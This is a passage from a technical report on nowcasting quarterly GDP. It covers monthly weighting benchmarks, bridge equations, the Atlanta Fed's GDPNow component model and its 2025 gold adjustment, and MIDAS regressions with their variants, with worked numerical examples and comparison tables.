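The error shrinks less in Clements and Galvão's test with industrial production than in the benchmark, mainly because monthly indicators measure GDP imperfectly. Suppose an indicator captures half of the variance of monthly GDP growth and is unrelated to the rest. Every share in the benchmark then halves, and even complete data for the quarter leave an error of 0.71. Between k = 0 and k = 2, the error shrinks by 22%, compared with 73% in the benchmark and 19% in the test.

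A forecaster who has all three monthly GDP figures for a quarter can still miss the quarterly figure. This is because the ONS bases its monthly figures on output alone, whereas its quarterly GDP averages measures of output, income and expenditure.

O'Keeffe and Petrova use monthly data directly for consumption and trade, but some other components of GDP are published only in the quarterly accounts. For those components, the offset does not rise above zero before the official release, and the forecaster has to infer them from related series.

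Correlation between months can raise or lower the benchmark. If strong months tend to follow strong months, data for the previous quarter already help predict the new one, so the starting error is smaller and new data can reduce it by less. In a working paper, Mariano and Murasawa (2000) estimated a month-to-month correlation of 0.56 for the common factor behind US GDP and four monthly indicators in 1959–1998. GDP growth itself is probably less persistent, because the part that the factor did not explain tended to reverse.

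Early data are less informative when a change later reverses. A strike or a plant closure lowers output in one month and raises growth in a later one, so a forecaster who sees only the fall may take it for a lasting change. The next table, also calculated for this report, compares these cases. Each row is scaled so that its standard deviation of quarterly growth is 1, and the forecaster is assumed to make the best use of any correlation.

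| Standard deviation of the error | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Indicator captures half the monthly variance | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of 0.56 between neighbouring months | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Correlation of −0.3 between neighbouring months | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0 |

The positive correlation here makes uncertainty fall faster than in the independent case, but the negative one in the last row does not. The last row therefore contradicts Tödter's remark that correlation of either sign makes uncertainty fall faster.

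Revisions to monthly figures add a further error, and their effect on quarterly growth depends on which month is revised. In November 2025 the ONS raised its figure for July's growth in industrial production by 0.3 points. July is the first month of its quarter, so the revision added the full 0.3 points to third-quarter production growth. A revision of the same size to September's growth would have added 0.1 points.

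Tödter compared a benchmark of this kind with published forecasts, using quarters within a year instead of months within a quarter. The weights on quarterly growth rates in annual growth rise from ¼ to 1 and fall back to ¼. Once the last quarter of the previous year is known, 68% of the variance in annual growth remains unexplained. This share falls to 32% after the first quarter of the current year and to 11% after the second. Tödter then examined forecasts of German growth from 1999 to 2009 by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys forecasters. When the benchmark leaves 11% unexplained, the Bundesbank's forecasts still had 26% of their original mean squared error and the Consensus forecasts 23%. The gap is not a clean measure of how well the forecasters used their information, because Tödter assumed that they had one quarter less data than the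 calendar suggests, and later revisions also affect the comparison.

### Other targets

The five weights apply to the growth of a quarterly total or average, but not to the growth of a stock, a quantity measured at a point in time, such as the money supply at the end of a month. A stock's fourth-quarter growth runs from the end of September to the end of December, so it is the sum of growth in October, November and December. Growth in August and September has no weight, and there is no carry-over.

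| Target | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Variance known at k = 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the quarterly average | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ | 26%, 74%, 95%, 100% |
| Growth from the end of September to the end of December | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0%, 33%, 67%, 100% |

With the monthly figures from the worked example, growth from the end of one quarter to the end of the next would be 0.9% instead of 0.83%. The last month accounts for a third of the variance in this measure instead of a nineteenth, so a forecaster gains much more by waiting for that month's figure.

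The same series can serve as either kind of target. Quarterly inflation can mean the change in average prices between two quarters, which calls for the five weights, or the change in prices from September to December, which calls for equal weights. Annual growth has the same ambiguity. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Data Insight* that US GDP grew by 2.2% in 2013 when comparing yearly averages, but by 3.1% from the fourth quarter of 2012 to the fourth quarter of 2013. The second rate depends only on growth during 2013, while the first also includes carry-over from 2012.

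## Bridge equations and building GDP from its components

The example in the last section treated the monthly series as GDP itself. Most monthly indicators cover only part of the economy, so a forecaster also needs an equation that turns indicator growth into GDP growth. Bridge equations, the quarterly regressions introduced in the first section, do this once the forecaster has filled in the indicators' missing months. According to *MIDAS and bridge equations* (Schumacher, 2014), central banks use them widely because they are transparent and easy to estimate. A forecaster can write one equation for the whole of GDP or one for each component, as the Atlanta Fed does in GDPNow.

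### The procedure

1. **Choose the indicators.** Zheng and Rossiter (2006), in *Using Monthly Indicators to Predict Quarterly GDP*, built a bridge equation for Canada. They considered only series with a publication lag under 50 days and avoided those with frequent, large revisions. They started with many candidates and dropped the least significant one at a time. Five survived: consumer confidence, hours worked, housing starts, retail sales and US industrial production.
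2. **Forecast the missing months.** A common choice is an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past. With x(m) for the indicator's growth in month m:

   x(m) = α₀ + α₁x(m−1) + … + αₚx(m−p) + u(m)

3. **Aggregate to the quarter.** Monthly growth rates take the five weights from the last section. For a survey index, the forecaster averages the three months.
4. **Put the result into the quarterly regression.** With y(q) for GDP growth in quarter q and x(q) for the aggregated indicator:

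   y(q) = β₀ + λy(q−1) + β₁x(q) + β₂x(q−1) + … + ε(q)

5. **Repeat at the next release.** A new monthly figure replaces one forecast and usually changes the forecasts for later months. The quarterly coefficients stay the same until another complete quarter of data is available.

The accuracy of a bridge equation depends heavily on the choice of indicator. Schumacher estimated single-indicator bridge equations for euro-area GDP with about 70 indicators and compared their mean squared errors with that of an autoregression of GDP growth. For nowcasts made in the last month of each quarter in 2008–2009, the median equation's error was 68% of the autoregression's, and the best tenth of equations had 28% or less. In 2010–2013 the median was 175%, as the autoregression had become much harder to beat after its own mean squared error fell from 2.26 to 0.10. Averaging the nowcasts from many equations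 gave steadier results than relying on one.

### The worked example continued

Suppose that past quarters give this equation, with both growth rates in per cent per quarter:

GDP growth = 0.2 + 0.5x

Before October's figure came out, assuming average growth in the missing months gave an estimate of 0.53% for the indicator's quarterly growth, so the nowcast was 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.53 ≈ 0.47%. October's strong figure raised the estimate for the indicator to 0.83% and the nowcast to 0.62%.

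The error of such a nowcast has two parts:

GDP growth − nowcast = 0.5 × (actual x − estimated x) + ε

The first part comes from the missing months and disappears when the quarter is complete. The second part, ε, is the movement in GDP that the indicator does not capture, and it remains at every offset. The next table shows the first part when the forecaster's figure for each missing month is 0.1 percentage points too low.

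| k | Total weight of the missing months | Error in x | Error in the GDP nowcast | Annualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | about 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | about 0.2 |
| 2 | ⅓ | 0.03 | 0.02 | less than 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same mistake thus costs six times as much at k = 0 as at k = 2.

### Choosing the monthly forecasting model

The forecaster in the example assumed average growth for November and December. Assuming instead that October's 0.5% growth would continue gives x = 1.13% and raises the nowcast from 0.62% to 0.77%. The data and the bridge equation are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the assumption about the missing months.

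Zheng and Rossiter compared three ways of doing so. The simplest repeats the latest monthly growth rate. The second is an autoregression, re-estimated every month on the last ten years of data. The third is a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), which forecasts several series together from their past values. It pulls its many coefficients towards values the forecaster considered plausible beforehand, so that the model is less likely to fit noise.

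They tested the methods on 20 quarters, from 1999:Q3 to 2004:Q2, using revised data. The table gives the RMSE of the GDP nowcast in annualised percentage points. The figures for one and two months in the first and third rows are calculated from the contributions they report for each data release. Retail sales lag the other series by one month throughout.

| Method for the missing months | No data for the quarter | One month | Two months | Complete |
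|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest growth rate | 3.73 | 3.17 | 1.30 | 1.27 |
| Autoregression | 1.81 | 1.99 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| BVAR | 2.21 | 2.06 | 1.40 | 1.27 |

At the start of the quarter, the worst of the three methods has twice the error of the best. With two months of data their errors are almost equal, and with complete data they must be equal because nothing is left to forecast. Work on the monthly model therefore improves accuracy mainly in the first half of the quarter.

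The autoregression's nowcasts got slightly worse when the first month's data came in, although that month has the largest weight. Its forecasts of three of the four indicators also got worse, and only its consumer confidence forecast improved. For housing starts, the RMSE of the quarterly growth forecast rose from 8.75 to 11.90 points, probably because monthly housing starts are volatile and the model carried an unusual month forward into the next two. With one month of data, the BVAR predicted hours worked, housing starts and consumer confidence more accurately than the autoregression, but its GDP nowcast was no better.

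The remaining 1.27 points come from the quarterly regression. An autoregression of GDP growth had an RMSE of 0.81 over the same period, so the bridge equation was less accurate even with complete monthly data. The bridge equation's advantage was timing, because the autoregression could not be run until Canada published the previous quarter's GDP, about two months after that quarter ended. Twenty quarters are too few to say whether the ranking would hold elsewhere.

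### How GDPNow builds its estimate

Lawrence Klein and E. Sojo described the component approach in 1989. They predicted, for example, quarterly spending on clothing and shoes from monthly sales at clothing shops, and added up the forecasts for all the components. Atlanta Fed economist Patrick Higgins developed GDPNow, a modern version with 13 components (Higgins 2014). He works through one of them, business investment in structures, in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (2025). The example dates from early October 2025, when July was the only month of the third quarter with construction data. The growth rates are annualised differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages.

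1. **Estimate a common factor.** The model summarises 126 monthly series in one index of economic activity, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the month's ISM manufacturing survey is not out, the model forecasts the index from its last three values. The index stood at −0.14 for August and −0.31 for September.
2. **Fill in the missing source data.** A monthly equation predicts growth in inflation-adjusted construction spending:

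   construction growth = 0.59 + 10.62 × factor + terms for the previous four months

   September's factor alone took about 3.3 points off that month's annualised growth, or 0.3% at a monthly rate.
3. **Apply the bridge equation.** The model adds up construction spending for July to September, compares it with April to June and gets growth of −6.8%. The bridge equation is

   structures investment growth = 0.95 + 0.97 × construction growth

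   and gives −5.6%. If the monthly data matched the national accounts perfectly, the two coefficients would be 0 and 1.
4. **Add the remaining parts of the component.** The equation covers 91% of structures investment. Oil and gas wells (8%, with a forecast of −6.8%) have their own monthly indicator. Mining structures (1%, −67.5%) have none, so the model extrapolates from past quarters. Weighting the three forecasts by their shares gives −6.3%.
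5. **Combine the result with a quarterly forecast.** A BVAR that uses only past quarterly data for the 13 components predicted −1.7%. The model gives it a weight of 12.5% and the bridge forecast 87.5%, for a final figure of −5.8%.
6. **Aggregate the 13 components.** Structures made up 2.9% of GDP, so their decline took about 0.17 points off GDP growth, which the model put at 3.8%.

For the last step the model uses BEA's chain-weighting method. It values the quantities of both quarters once at the old prices and once at the new ones, and takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors:

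GDP this quarter ÷ GDP last quarter = √[(Σp₀q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₀)]

Here p and q are prices and quantities, 0 marks last quarter and 1 this quarter, and imports enter with a minus sign. For small changes, the result is close to the sum of each component's growth times its share of GDP.

The weights in the fifth step depend on how accurate the two forecasts have been at the same stage of past quarters. This slightly condensed table from Higgins's slides compares the first nowcast for 2025:Q3 with one made just after the quarter ended.

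| Component | Share of GDP | Main monthly source data | Bridge weight, 31 July | Bridge weight, 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 21.2% | Retail sales, car sales, consumer prices | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consumer services | 47.0% | Restaurant sales, utility output, travel trade | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equipment | 5.3% | Manufacturers' shipments, trade in capital goods | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Intellectual property | 5.5% | Employment in related industries | 0.42 | 0.76 |
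| Structures | 2.9% | Construction spending, oil drilling | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Housing investment | 3.9% | Housing starts, home sales, construction spending | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Change in inventories | −0.2% | Wholesale, retail and factory inventories | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Goods exports | 6.8% | Monthly trade reports | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Goods imports | 10.8% (subtracted) | Monthly trade reports | 0.12 | 1.00 |
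| Services exports | 3.9% | Monthly trade reports | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Services imports | 2.9% (subtracted) | Monthly trade reports | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Federal government | 6.4% | Treasury statement, federal employment | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| State and local government | 10.8% | Employment, construction spending | 0.46 | 0.94 |

On 31 July there were no hard data for the quarter, so a bridge forecast of trade would have used only filled-in monthly values, and the model gave it almost no weight. Consumption is an exception, where the Atlanta Fed fixes the bridge weight at 1 because BEA itself publishes monthly consumer spending.

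The factor affects GDPNow only through the estimates for missing months, but it can still visibly change the GDP estimate. After the ISM survey was released on 2 September 2025, August's factor came out well below the model's forecast. This helped to lower the GDP estimate from 3.5% to 3.0%, although the survey is not a source for any GDP component.

### Changes to the model

The Atlanta Fed normally keeps GDPNow's code fixed during a quarter, so it makes changes right after BEA's advance estimate. This rule removes the temptation to adjust the model whenever it produces an odd number, but a known fault can stay in place for up to three months.

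The bank keeps a public list of modifications, which it last updated on 30 October 2026. The main entries for 2017–2025 are in the Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025):

- **October 2017:** The model began using the advance reports on durable goods and goods trade sooner for equipment investment, and split consumer services into five parts instead of two.
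- **April 2018:** A change to the factor model reduced the influence of the ISM survey, which had been causing large and partly predictable jumps in the estimate.
- **April 2020:** The model stopped replacing extreme monthly values before estimating the factor, since the old rule would have treated some of the pandemic's effects as outliers.
- **April 2022:** Ten dummy variables, one for each month from March to December 2020, kept the pandemic from distorting the equations that fill in missing months.
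- **January 2023:** Recent quarters began to count for more in setting the weights of the bridge and BVAR forecasts, mainly to raise the bridge weight for goods trade.
- **April 2025:** The standard model began to exclude gold from goods trade.

Gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December 2024 to $32.6 billion in January 2025, as owners moved gold to the United States ahead of possible tariffs. GDPNow subtracted these imports from GDP like any others, although most of the gold was only moving from foreign vaults to American ones. On 28 February the nowcast for the first quarter fell from 2.3% to −1.5%. The goods trade report that caused the fall did not show gold separately, and the full report with the gold figures came out on 6 March. From that day the Atlanta Fed published a second version without gold alongside the standard one, and on 30 April the second version became the standard.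 According to the Atlanta Fed, the March change was one of only two it has made to the code during a quarter. The other was in 2020, during the pandemic.

In *The Switch* (2025), Higgins estimated that removing gold imports would have raised the growth forecast by 3.6 percentage points if those imports had stayed at their January–February average in March. The actual gap between the forecasts with and without gold was a little more than half of that. The gap was smaller because the model forecast a smaller effect from gold in March, and because the quarterly BVAR, which does not use monthly trade data, still had some weight in the trade forecast.

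The current GDPNow model subtracts gold from both imports and exports. The advance trade report includes gold bars in a broader category, industrial supplies and materials, so each month GDPNow discards that category and forecasts its non-gold part with a five-variable BVAR until the full report comes out about a week later.

The bank ran both versions in parallel. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025), also by Higgins, reports final nowcasts of −2.7% from the standard version and −1.5% from the one without gold. BEA's first estimate for the quarter was −0.3%. Anyone calculating GDPNow's average error should therefore state which version they used for that quarter.

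### One equation or thirteen components

The component approach adds up the components of GDP as the national accounts do, so readers can see which ones changed the estimate, whereas a single equation for GDP shows only the total. On 4 September 2025, GDPNow's estimate stayed at 3.0%, but the contribution of net exports had fallen by 0.41 percentage points, while those of consumption and equipment had risen by 0.26 and 0.11.

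The two approaches can respond to the same figure in opposite directions. The trade report of early September 2025, which showed a surge in imports, lowered GDPNow's forecast of net exports because the accounts subtract imports from spending. It modestly raised the New York Fed's nowcast, which comes from a factor model, because imports usually grow when the economy does. A direct bridge equation with imports as an indicator would probably behave like the New York Fed's model. The accounting effect is certain, but it is incomplete if the imports also add to inventories and the forecaster has no data on those yet.

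A direct equation needs fewer series and can include surveys that have no counterpart in the accounts. It also comes with its own measure of uncertainty. Zheng and Rossiter's regression implies a 90% range of about ±2 annualised points, before any error from missing months. GDPNow has no single probability model from which to derive such a range. Its bridge equations, factor model and BVARs are separate, and Higgins describes the design as giving up some internal consistency for accuracy. The uncertainty of the total depends on how the component errors move together:

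variance of the GDP error = sum of the component variances + 2 × sum of the covariances between components

Those covariances matter in practice. The slides *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic* (TABE, 2021) give the average absolute errors of GDPNow's final nowcasts for six groups of components over 2014:Q2–2019:Q4. Net exports (0.43 points) and inventories (0.40) had the largest errors, while consumption, which makes up more than two-thirds of GDP, had an error of only 0.15. The six errors add up to 1.50 points, but the error for GDP was 0.51. If the component errors had been unrelated and roughly normal, the GDP error would have been about 0.69, so the component errors must have partly offset each other.

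Some of this offsetting has an economic cause. Imported goods that go into a warehouse lower net exports and raise inventories by the same amount, so a forecaster who misses both makes two errors that cancel. The errors do not cancel when the data capture only one side, as happened in the first quarter of 2025. GDPNow included the import surge but forecast that inventories would add only 0.30 percentage points to growth, while BEA's figure was 2.25. BEA had adjusted its March inventory data to allow for the imports, and the published monthly figures did not include that adjustment. A component model cannot predict such judgements, even if it copies the statisticians' arithmetic. The version of GDPNow without gold still missed GDP growth by only 1.2 points, because errors in other components partly offset its inventory error of almost 2 points.

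A small error for GDP is therefore weak evidence that the component forecasts are right. Since 2021, GDPNow's estimates made 80 days before the release have been slightly more accurate for total GDP than the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 professional forecasts, but slightly less accurate for the components. Higgins attributes the difference to luck, in that GDPNow's component errors happened to offset each other more than the consensus's did.

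Forecasters can also use some components of GDP without modelling all of them. *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, finds that consumption, or GDP without inventories and trade, has helped simple models beat an autoregression of GDP at short horizons. Both measures leave out the two components that are hardest for GDPNow to predict. Where monthly GDP figures exist, forecasters can also predict GDP for the missing months of the quarter. In *Forecasting Monthly GDP for Canada*, an OECD study, this helped most once one or two months of the quarter's GDP data were available.

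Higgins thinks building GDP from its components probably becomes more useful as the official release approaches, and GDPNow's weights are consistent with this. Early in the quarter, most components have no source data, so the accounting detail makes the estimate easier to interpret but adds little information. A direct equation with a few timely indicators is then a reasonable choice and takes much less work. By the last weeks before the release, the forecaster has much of the data that BEA will use, and following BEA's calculation makes better use of it than a direct equation does.

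## MIDAS regressions: using the months that have arrived

A bridge equation needs forecasts of the months that are still missing. A MIDAS ("mixed data sampling") regression instead relates quarterly growth directly to the months already published. Eric Ghysels and colleagues developed the method in the 2000s, mainly to predict the volatility of financial markets. Clements and Galvão were among the first to apply it to GDP.

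The main obstacle is the number of coefficients. Andreou and colleagues count about 66 trading days in a quarter, so a regression with a coefficient for every day, a constant and a term for past growth has 68 coefficients. Their sample for 1999–2008 has only 40 quarters. Averaging the 66 days leaves three coefficients, but it gives a price from the first week of the quarter the same weight as one from the last. MIDAS compromises by letting the weights differ from day to day or month to month, but only along a smooth curve that depends on two parameters.

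### The equation and its weights

With time measured in quarters, one month is 1/3, and x(t) is the indicator in the last month of quarter t. The regression for horizon h is

growth(t) = β₀ + β₁ × [b(1) x(t − h) + b(2) x(t − h − 1/3) + … + b(K) x(t − h − (K − 1)/3)] + ε

The weights b add up to 1, so β₁ measures the size of the indicator's effect and the weights only its timing. With K = 12, these months enter the regression for 2026:Q4:

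| h | Newest month, weight b(1) | Second-newest, b(2) | Oldest, b(12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2026 | August 2026 | October 2025 |
| 2/3 | October 2026 | September 2026 | November 2025 |
| 1/3 | November 2026 | October 2026 | December 2025 |

The usual weight function is the exponential Almon lag, named after the economist Shirley Almon. For the j-th newest month,

b(j) = exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²) ÷ [exp(θ₁ + θ₂) + exp(2θ₁ + 4θ₂) + … + exp(Kθ₁ + K²θ₂)]

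Take three months with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = −0.1. The exponentials are 0.905, 0.670 and 0.407, which add up to 1.982, so the weights are about 0.46, 0.34 and 0.21. The monthly growth rates in the earlier worked example were 0.5% in October, 0.1% in September and 0.2% in August. Their weighted average is 0.30%, compared with 0.27% for a plain average. Other values of θ give other shapes:

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Weights, newest first | Weighted average |
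|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.27% |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.46, 0.34, 0.21 | 0.30% |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 0.42% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.27, 0.45, 0.27 | 0.24% |

The weights implied by published values of θ depend on how the months are numbered. Clements and Galvão number the newest month 1, while Schumacher numbers it 0. Both conventions allow the same set of curves, but θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = −0.1 give weights of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26 only in Schumacher's numbering.

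Exponential weights are always positive, which Andreou and colleagues consider reasonable for many applications, but this rules out some plausible patterns. For instance, if a strong month tends to be followed by a weak one, the best forecast might give the newest month a positive weight and the month before it a negative one.

### Estimating a regression for each offset

Because θ appears inside an exponential, ordinary least squares cannot estimate the whole equation at once. Clements and Galvão split the work:

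1. Choose trial values of θ₁ and θ₂ and calculate the weighted average of the indicator for every past quarter.
2. Regress GDP growth on that average by ordinary least squares, which gives β₀ and β₁.
3. Adjust θ₁ and θ₂ and repeat until the sum of squared errors stops falling.
4. Start again from other trial values, because the search can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

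They used two years of monthly data, so three parameters (β₁, θ₁ and θ₂) did the work of 24 separate coefficients.

The forecaster has to repeat this for each offset. Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher (2009), in *MIDAS versus mixed-frequency VAR*, point out that the gap between the latest indicator month and the latest GDP quarter changes every month, and the regression changes with it. The benchmark from the section on monthly weights shows by how much. Suppose the indicator is monthly GDP itself, months are independent and average monthly growth is 0.2%. The ideal coefficients are then:

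| h | Ideal weights, newest month first | β₁ | β₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2/3 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 0.25, 0.38, 0.25, 0.13 | 2.67 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.11, 0.22, 0.33, 0.22, 0.11 | 3 | 0 |

The constant takes the place of the missing months. At h = 2/3 it contains the average growth of November and December, and it shrinks to zero as the data for those months arrive. The slope grows because the known months account for more of the quarter.

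With October's figure, the ideal coefficients give a nowcast of 0.83%, the same as filling in November and December with average growth. The exponential weights from the first example (0.46, 0.34 and 0.21) are close to the ideal weights for this horizon. With the same β₀ and β₁, they give a nowcast of 0.2 + 2 × 0.303 ≈ 0.81%.

Direct estimation makes revisions harder to interpret. Suppose November's growth is exactly average, and so no surprise. If the forecaster moves from the exponential weights at h = 2/3 to the ideal ones at h = 1/3, the nowcast still rises from 0.81% to 0.83%, only because the coefficients differ. To separate the effect of the data from that of the coefficients, the forecaster can calculate the new regression's nowcast twice, once with November's actual figure and once with the expected one. If growth was 0.4% instead of the expected 0.2%, the two nowcasts differ by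 2.67 × 0.25 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13 points. That part of the revision is due to the data, and the rest to the change of regression.

Filling in the missing months avoids this problem within the quarter, because the quarterly coefficients stay the same. According to Schumacher, this approach should be more accurate if the monthly forecasting model is correct, while direct estimation is safer if it is not. A monthly model can carry an unusual value forward, as the autoregression in Zheng and Rossiter's test probably did. A direct regression uses past GDP figures to estimate how much weight to give the first month, so a volatile series would tend to get a small coefficient. However, the forecaster then has to use the same few quarters to estimate new coefficients for every offset.

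Schumacher also describes iterative MIDAS, an intermediate version that fills in the missing months with an autoregression but estimates the monthly weights instead of taking them from the arithmetic of quarterly growth. Comparing it with standard MIDAS and bridge equations shows whether a difference in accuracy comes from the weights or from filling in the missing months. In Schumacher's euro-area test, neither of those two methods was consistently better than the other.

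### Adding last quarter's growth

GDP growth in one quarter often helps to predict growth in the next, so an obvious extension is to add a term λ × growth(t − 1). Clements and Galvão explain that this can distort the indicator's effect, because last quarter's growth also depended on the indicator, three months further back. The λ term therefore makes each month's effect recur a quarter later, and again the quarter after that.

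With the steep weights from the table (0.81, 0.18 and 0.01), β₁ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the total effects of the seven newest months are 0.81, 0.18, 0.01, 0.40, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.20. The seventh-newest month has a larger effect than the second-newest, and the pattern repeats every three months even if the indicator has no seasonal pattern.

Their remedy is to subtract from each indicator value λ times its value three months earlier:

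growth(t) = β₀ + λ growth(t − 1) + β₁ × weighted average of [x − λ × x three months earlier] + ε

This is called a common-factor restriction because the same expression in λ now applies to both growth and the indicator. In the example, last quarter's growth adds 0.40 to the weight on the fourth-newest month and the new term subtracts 0.40, leaving only the original weights. To estimate the model, Clements and Galvão get an initial value of λ from the errors of the regression without past growth, use it to adjust both series and re-estimate θ. They then search for the best values of all the parameters together.

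Other MIDAS equations, such as Schumacher's and those of Andreou and colleagues, omit the restriction and use a plain lagged-growth term. The distortion is small when λ is small, because the first echo is only λ times the original effect.

A more practical problem is that last quarter's growth may not be out yet. When Kuzin and colleagues wrote, the euro area's first-quarter GDP came out in mid-May. A forecaster nowcasting the second quarter in April had GDP only up to the fourth quarter of the previous year, and needed a regression with a two-quarter gap. GDP now comes out earlier, which has shortened this period but not removed it. Until 29 October 2026, anyone nowcasting US growth for the fourth quarter had official GDP only up to the second. A forecaster in this position can use growth from two quarters back with its own coefficient, nowcast the third quarter first and use that estimate,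 or leave past growth out of the regression. Each GDP release can therefore change the regression, just as a new month of data does.

### A free coefficient for each month

The weighting curve may be unnecessary with monthly indicators. Six months of data need only six coefficients and a constant, which ordinary least squares can estimate without trial values. Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher (2012) study this unrestricted version in *U-MIDAS*. It can reproduce any pattern of weights, including negative ones and those of a bridge equation. With enough lags it can also reproduce the common-factor version, so Foroni et al. do not impose that restriction.

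They tested the unrestricted version on simulated data, with 100 quarters for estimation and 50 for evaluation. "Persistence" in the next table is the correlation parameter that links each month, week or day to the one before. The figures are the average mean squared error of the unrestricted version divided by that of exponential MIDAS, so a value below 1 means the unrestricted version had the smaller average error.

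| Simulated data | Monthly indicator | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Persistence 0.5 | 0.93–0.94 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Persistence 0.9 | 0.91–0.92 | 1.07–1.09 | 1.22–1.24 |
| True weights exponential | 0.90–0.98 | 1.03–1.20 | 1.03–1.27 |

Free coefficients did better for persistent monthly data and clearly worse for persistent daily data, where there are too many coefficients to estimate well. Surprisingly, in the last row, the unrestricted version did better with monthly data even when the true weights followed the exponential curve. Its flexibility is unlikely to explain this, because the curve was correct. Foroni and colleagues suggest that difficulties with the nonlinear search may have contributed.

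Results with real data were less clear. The unrestricted version fitted past growth better for most of ten US indicators, but neither version was consistently better at nowcasting. With hours worked as the indicator, the unrestricted version's mean squared error was 27% lower within the estimation sample to 2006, but 20% higher for nowcasts of 1985–2006 made in the last month of each quarter. A good fit to past data is therefore a poor reason to choose the unrestricted version, and it is better to compare the two on quarters not used for estimation.

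### Daily financial prices

The weight curve matters most with daily data. Two months into a quarter, Andreou and colleagues can use 44 trading days from the current quarter as leads, together with the 66 days of the previous quarter. Forty quarters of GDP are too few to estimate a separate coefficient for each of these 110 days, but one or two weight curves need only a few parameters.

Andreou and colleagues use the 2008 crisis as an example of financial prices reflecting news early. Most measures of real activity were still stable months after Lehman Brothers failed, while the collapse of credit markets already pointed to serious trouble. The general case for using financial prices is less convincing, because earlier studies using monthly or quarterly averages of them found mixed and fragile gains. Andreou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the averaging, which discards the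 timing within the quarter.

### Many indicators

Clements and Galvão put ten leading indicators into one MIDAS equation. It had a constant, plus a slope and two weight parameters for each indicator, which made 31 parameters in total. Running a separate regression for each indicator and averaging the forecasts worked better in their test. Andreou and colleagues did this with 93 daily series, from commodity prices to government bond yields, and gave more weight to series whose past forecasts had smaller errors. Averaging keeps each regression small, but none of them can account for the overlap between indicators.

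Factor methods combine overlapping indicators before the regression is estimated. *Factor-MIDAS for Now- and Forecasting with Ragged-Edge Data* (Marcellino and Schumacher, 2007) summarises 111 monthly German indicators in a common factor, which takes the place of x in the MIDAS equation. The simplest version, with one factor and only its newest month, did best overall. The data began in 1992 and the evaluation in 1998, which left few quarters for estimating anything more elaborate. Andreou and colleagues similarly reduced 991 daily series to a few factors, but put only one daily factor in each regression.

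A third approach keeps the individual indicators and penalises large coefficients. In *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020) point out that a regression on 35 monthly indicators, with a year of data for each, would have 420 free coefficients, while the United States has fewer than 300 quarters of post-war GDP data.

They first replace the exponential curve with a sum of fixed curves (one flat, one sloping and others with more bends), each with its own coefficient. The coefficients then enter the equation linearly, which makes the estimation much easier. Four such curves reduce an indicator's twelve monthly coefficients to four. Their 34 macroeconomic series would still need 136 coefficients, and each estimation window has only 60 quarters. They therefore add a penalty, called the sparse-group LASSO, and choose the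 coefficients b that minimise

mean squared error + 2γ × [α × sum of |b| + (1 − α) × sum over groups of √(sum of b² in the group)]

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its two parts. The first part, the ordinary LASSO, can set individual coefficients to zero. The second part treats all the coefficients of one indicator as a group, so it can remove an indicator altogether.

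For example, suppose a model has two coefficients of 3 and 4, and α = 0.5. If both belong to the same indicator, the expression in square brackets is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6. If they belong to two different indicators, it is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 7. The penalty is therefore lower for using one indicator more fully than for adding a second. Babii and colleagues choose the values of γ and α that best predict blocks of consecutive quarters left out of the estimation.

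Mogliani and Simoni (2019), in *Bayesian MIDAS Penalized Regressions*, develop a related Bayesian method. They also penalise coefficients by group, but use a prior distribution that allows an indicator to have no effect.

Selecting indicators works best when a few of them matter, and factors work best when many indicators move together. A forecaster can use both. *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* (2023) puts factors and weighted individual indicators into one sparse-group LASSO regression. *Factor-Augmented Machine Learning Panel Regressions* (2026) extends this combination to panels, which follow many units over time instead of a single economy.

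### Two ways to handle the ragged edge

When an equation contains several indicators, each can have its own cut-off. Babii and colleagues' general equation allows this by giving each indicator its own number of available months in the quarter. On 5 December 2026, twelve months of data would run to November for the ISM survey, to October for retail sales and to September for trade. The forecaster estimates the equation on past quarters with the same three cut-offs. The next trade and retail reports each change one cut-off, so the forecaster needs three different regressions between 5 and 16 December.

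The other method, realignment, moves each series forward by its publication lag so that the newest figures all stand in the same row. Marcellino and Schumacher write it as

realigned x in month T = original x in month (T − publication lag)

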